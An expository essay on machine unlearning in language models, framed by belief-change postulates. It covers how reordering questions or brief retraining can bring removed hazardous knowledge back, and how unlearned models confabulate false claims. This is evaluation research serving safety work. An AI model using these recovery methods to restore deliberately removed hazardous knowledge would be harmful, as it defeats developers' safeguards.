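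Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question can also restore a removed answer. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a test on a model that handles images and text. The unlearned models got 25 percent of the science questions they had answered wrongly right in every other order tested, compared with 6 percent for a model retrained without the material. The difference almost disappeared on another set of questions.

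### Inclusion and vacuity

Under the inclusion rule, giving up a belief adds no new ones. Unlearned models, however, often give new false answers. Peleg and colleagues asked their models about an episode in a famous singer's life that the models were supposed to have forgotten. Those unlearned with gradient difference and NPO made damaging false claims about her.

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) explains how this can happen. Its method steers a model's activity away from a memorised answer while the model runs. The model still processes the subject and the relation, so it gives another plausible answer instead. In one example, a steered model answered "yes" to a question and supported the answer with a title that doesn't exist.

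A developer who wants to satisfy inclusion can train the model to admit ignorance instead, as JensUn++ does. Peleg and colleagues used both JensUn++ and gradient difference to remove four topics from the same Llama model. When asked about those topics, the model replied with gibberish 84 percent of the time after gradient difference and never after JensUn++. Gibberish arguably adds no beliefs, so it may also satisfy inclusion, but few customers would accept it.

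Vacuity requires that giving up a belief the reasoner never held changes nothing. The usual training methods, such as gradient ascent and NPO, don't ensure this. They lower an answer's probability whether or not the model knew it, so they can alter the weights, and perhaps damage other knowledge, without removing anything the model knew. A developer can avoid this by testing the model first and leaving facts it doesn't know out of the forget set, as Wang and colleagues did.

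### Success

Under the success postulate, a belief is either present or gone, but a language model's knowledge can fade gradually. Its most probable answer may be wrong while the right answer still has a substantial probability.

*Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* traces this by blending the weights of an original model, θ₀, with those of its unlearned version, θᵤ:

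θ(t) = (1 − t) θ₀ + t θᵤ

The blended model is the original model at t = 0 and the unlearned one at t = 1. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) reports that the blended model behaved much like the original for much of the way between them, with strong forgetting only near certain points. It stopped reproducing the unwanted wording before it lost the underlying knowledge. Real training does not necessarily follow this straight path, but the result suggests that stopping as soon as a model no longer recites the text may leave the knowledge in place.

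Removal can also be nearly complete. When Peleg and colleagues used JensUn++ to remove four topics from Llama one after another, 3 percent of the facts could still be recovered with at least one of their ordinary questions. All of these belonged to the last topic, so the later removals hadn't brought the earlier facts back. Removing the four topics together left between 0 and 10 percent recoverable, depending on the model. This was slightly less effective than removing them in turn, but it preserved harmless knowledge slightly better.

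### Recovery

The recovery rule suits a reasoner who gave up a belief by mistake, but a developer removing hazardous knowledge does not want it to hold. In Deeb and Roger's experiments, relearning some removed facts even brought back unrelated facts that had also been removed.

Recovery doesn't require this. When a reasoner gives up two unrelated beliefs, recovery requires only that restoring both brings everything back. Belief-change theory can still describe what happened, since the unlearned models behaved as if they had kept many sentences of the form "if A, then B", like the one that brought back Wyatt's brother.

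*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) sorts removals by whether brief retraining can reverse them and whether they ruin the model's other abilities. Ideally, a removal would be irreversible without ruining other abilities, but the paper says this is still hard to achieve. Among the techniques it compared, only retraining reliably restored forgotten knowledge, so a developer who doesn't test with retraining could miss that the knowledge is recoverable.

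Peleg and colleagues retrained their jointly unlearned models, and the fewest facts returned in those unlearned with JensUn++. However, they retrained on the harmless questions from the retain set. Reteaching part of the forget set, as Deeb and Roger did, is a harder test, especially for a method that works by teaching refusals.

### What should a model believe after a removal?

These comparisons assume that somebody knows what the model ought to believe afterwards. Hase and colleagues doubt that this can always be known. If Obama and Trudeau were compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and there is no agreed way to decide which is most likely. Denying a true fact often creates the same difficulty. For example, if the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, it is unclear where the model should believe he lives.

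A reasoner who only gives up a belief doesn't have to choose a replacement. Aravanis (2025), in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, sets out the standard account in terms of possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things might be:

[K ÷ A] = [K] ∪ min([¬A])

When a person gives up a belief A, the set of worlds she considers possible becomes [K] ∪ min([¬A]), where [K] contains the worlds that fit all her original beliefs and min([¬A]) contains the most plausible worlds in which A is false. If she gives up the belief that Napoleon was born in Ajaccio, she still thinks he may have been, but she also considers the most plausible alternatives, perhaps other towns in Corsica. A language model has to give every possible continuation a probability, and this formula doesn't supply those probabilities.

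The consequences of a belief change also depend on the reasoner's other beliefs. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle. "All ravens are black" is equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a green apple is evidence for it. The strength of that evidence depends on how many unseen objects you think there are, and two rational people can disagree about that. In 2024, Hase and colleagues knew of no work on editing that had taken a model's own background beliefs into account. Wei and colleagues and Wang and colleagues have since begun to do so by checking which supporting facts the particular model has learned.

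It is also unclear whose beliefs a developer is changing. A model trained on many people's writing may imitate different speakers in different contexts, so removing knowledge from one imitated speaker might leave it intact in another. Or the model may be more like a database, with nothing that keeps its contents consistent. Training models to be truthful pushes them towards one coherent set of beliefs, but Hase and colleagues say nobody knows how far. For removing hazards, it seems safer to treat the model as a database, because the developer then has to find the supporting facts herself.

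The most basic reason Hase and colleagues give for doubt is that predicting the next token in a fixed collection of text never requires a model to revise a belief when the world changes. There is therefore little reason to expect a few more steps of similar training to produce a rational revision. But they also cite evidence that models sometimes learn to rely more on sources that have proved informative, so some ability of this kind may exist.

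### Training described as belief change

Aravanis argues for a closer connection, using networks whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. The inputs for which such a network outputs 1 define a logical formula, which he treats as the network's belief. One of his example networks has three inputs, a, b and c, and learns to output 1 when at least two of them are 1.

| Stage of training | The network answers 1 when | Correct answers |
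|---|---|---|
| 1 | always | 50% |
| 2 | at least one input is 1 | 62.5% |
| 3 | a or b is 1 | 75% |
| 4 | at least two inputs are 1 | 100% |

He proves that each step of training has the same effect as a revision followed by a contraction:

next K = (K * φ) ÷ ψ

Here * stands for revision, and φ and ψ are sentences about the inputs. A single revision rule and a single contraction rule can cover all of training, and both satisfy standard conditions on repeated belief change. The proof assumes, in effect, that the network's answer for any given input changes at most once during training. Aravanis says this often happens in practice but isn't guaranteed. His other example, a network that learns to tell handwritten zeros from ones using 30 images, is also small.

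The theorem shows that belief-change theory can describe this kind of training. It doesn't show that training a network to forget A produces K ÷ A, because the proof defines φ and ψ using the network's state both before and after each step. In the three-input example, the network outputs 1 in fewer cases at every stage, so all the changes come from revision and the contractions have no effect.

The connection may also be useful in practice. Aravanis cites Schwind and colleagues, who built a learning system from gradual belief-change operations and found it competitive with standard methods at sorting examples into two classes.

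### The postulates as a specification

Almeida and Casals suggest using AGM theory to specify what a system should do and letting engineers decide how it does it. They call this a design hypothesis, and say that beliefs stored in a network's weights need new methods for identifying and changing them. On this approach, a network that breaks a postulate doesn't refute the theory, just as a bridge that sags doesn't refute the building code. A developer could turn the postulates into tests:

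| Postulate | Test after removal |
|---|---|
| Closure | Can a separate reasoner infer a target from the model's remaining answers? |
| Inclusion | Does the model confidently give false answers that it didn't give before? |
| Vacuity | Does trying to remove a fact it never knew leave its other answers unchanged? |
| Success | Has every target gone, counted one by one? |
| Extensionality | Do reversed, reordered and translated questions give the same result? |
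| Recovery | If the developer reteaches some targets, do the others stay away? |

The last test reverses the postulate, since the developer wants recovery to fail. She may also want to relax inclusion, because a false answer that misleads an attacker could be acceptable in a hazardous field. A false claim about a real person would not be acceptable.

### Beliefs kept outside the weights

The theory applies most directly when a system keeps its beliefs in an explicit list. A truth maintenance system, which Jon Doyle described in 1979, records the reasons for each belief. It might record that Ron and Ginny are siblings because both are children of Arthur and Molly. If someone deletes Ginny's parentage, the system automatically withdraws the conclusion that they are siblings, unless it has another reason for it. In Hase and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, editing the model changed a person's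 school but not the job that depended on it.

Almeida and Casals describe how such a system could carry out kernel contraction. A program follows the recorded reasons back from the unwanted belief, collects the assumptions behind each line of reasoning, and narrows these collections down to the kernels. After deleting assumptions, it updates the beliefs that depended on them.

The recorded reasons don't determine which assumptions are worth keeping. Systems that combine the theory with practical engineering are also fairly rare, according to Almeida and Casals. Their examples include tools for repairing ontologies, which are formal descriptions of a field's concepts and their relationships.

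Some language models, like the one Zhao and colleagues built, look up specific facts in a database, and the same procedure could be used on the database entries. A program could use the entries and a stated list of rules to find every kernel, then choose deletions for all the targets together. But the guarantee would cover only those entries and rules, not what is stored in the model's weights or what the model can find on the web.
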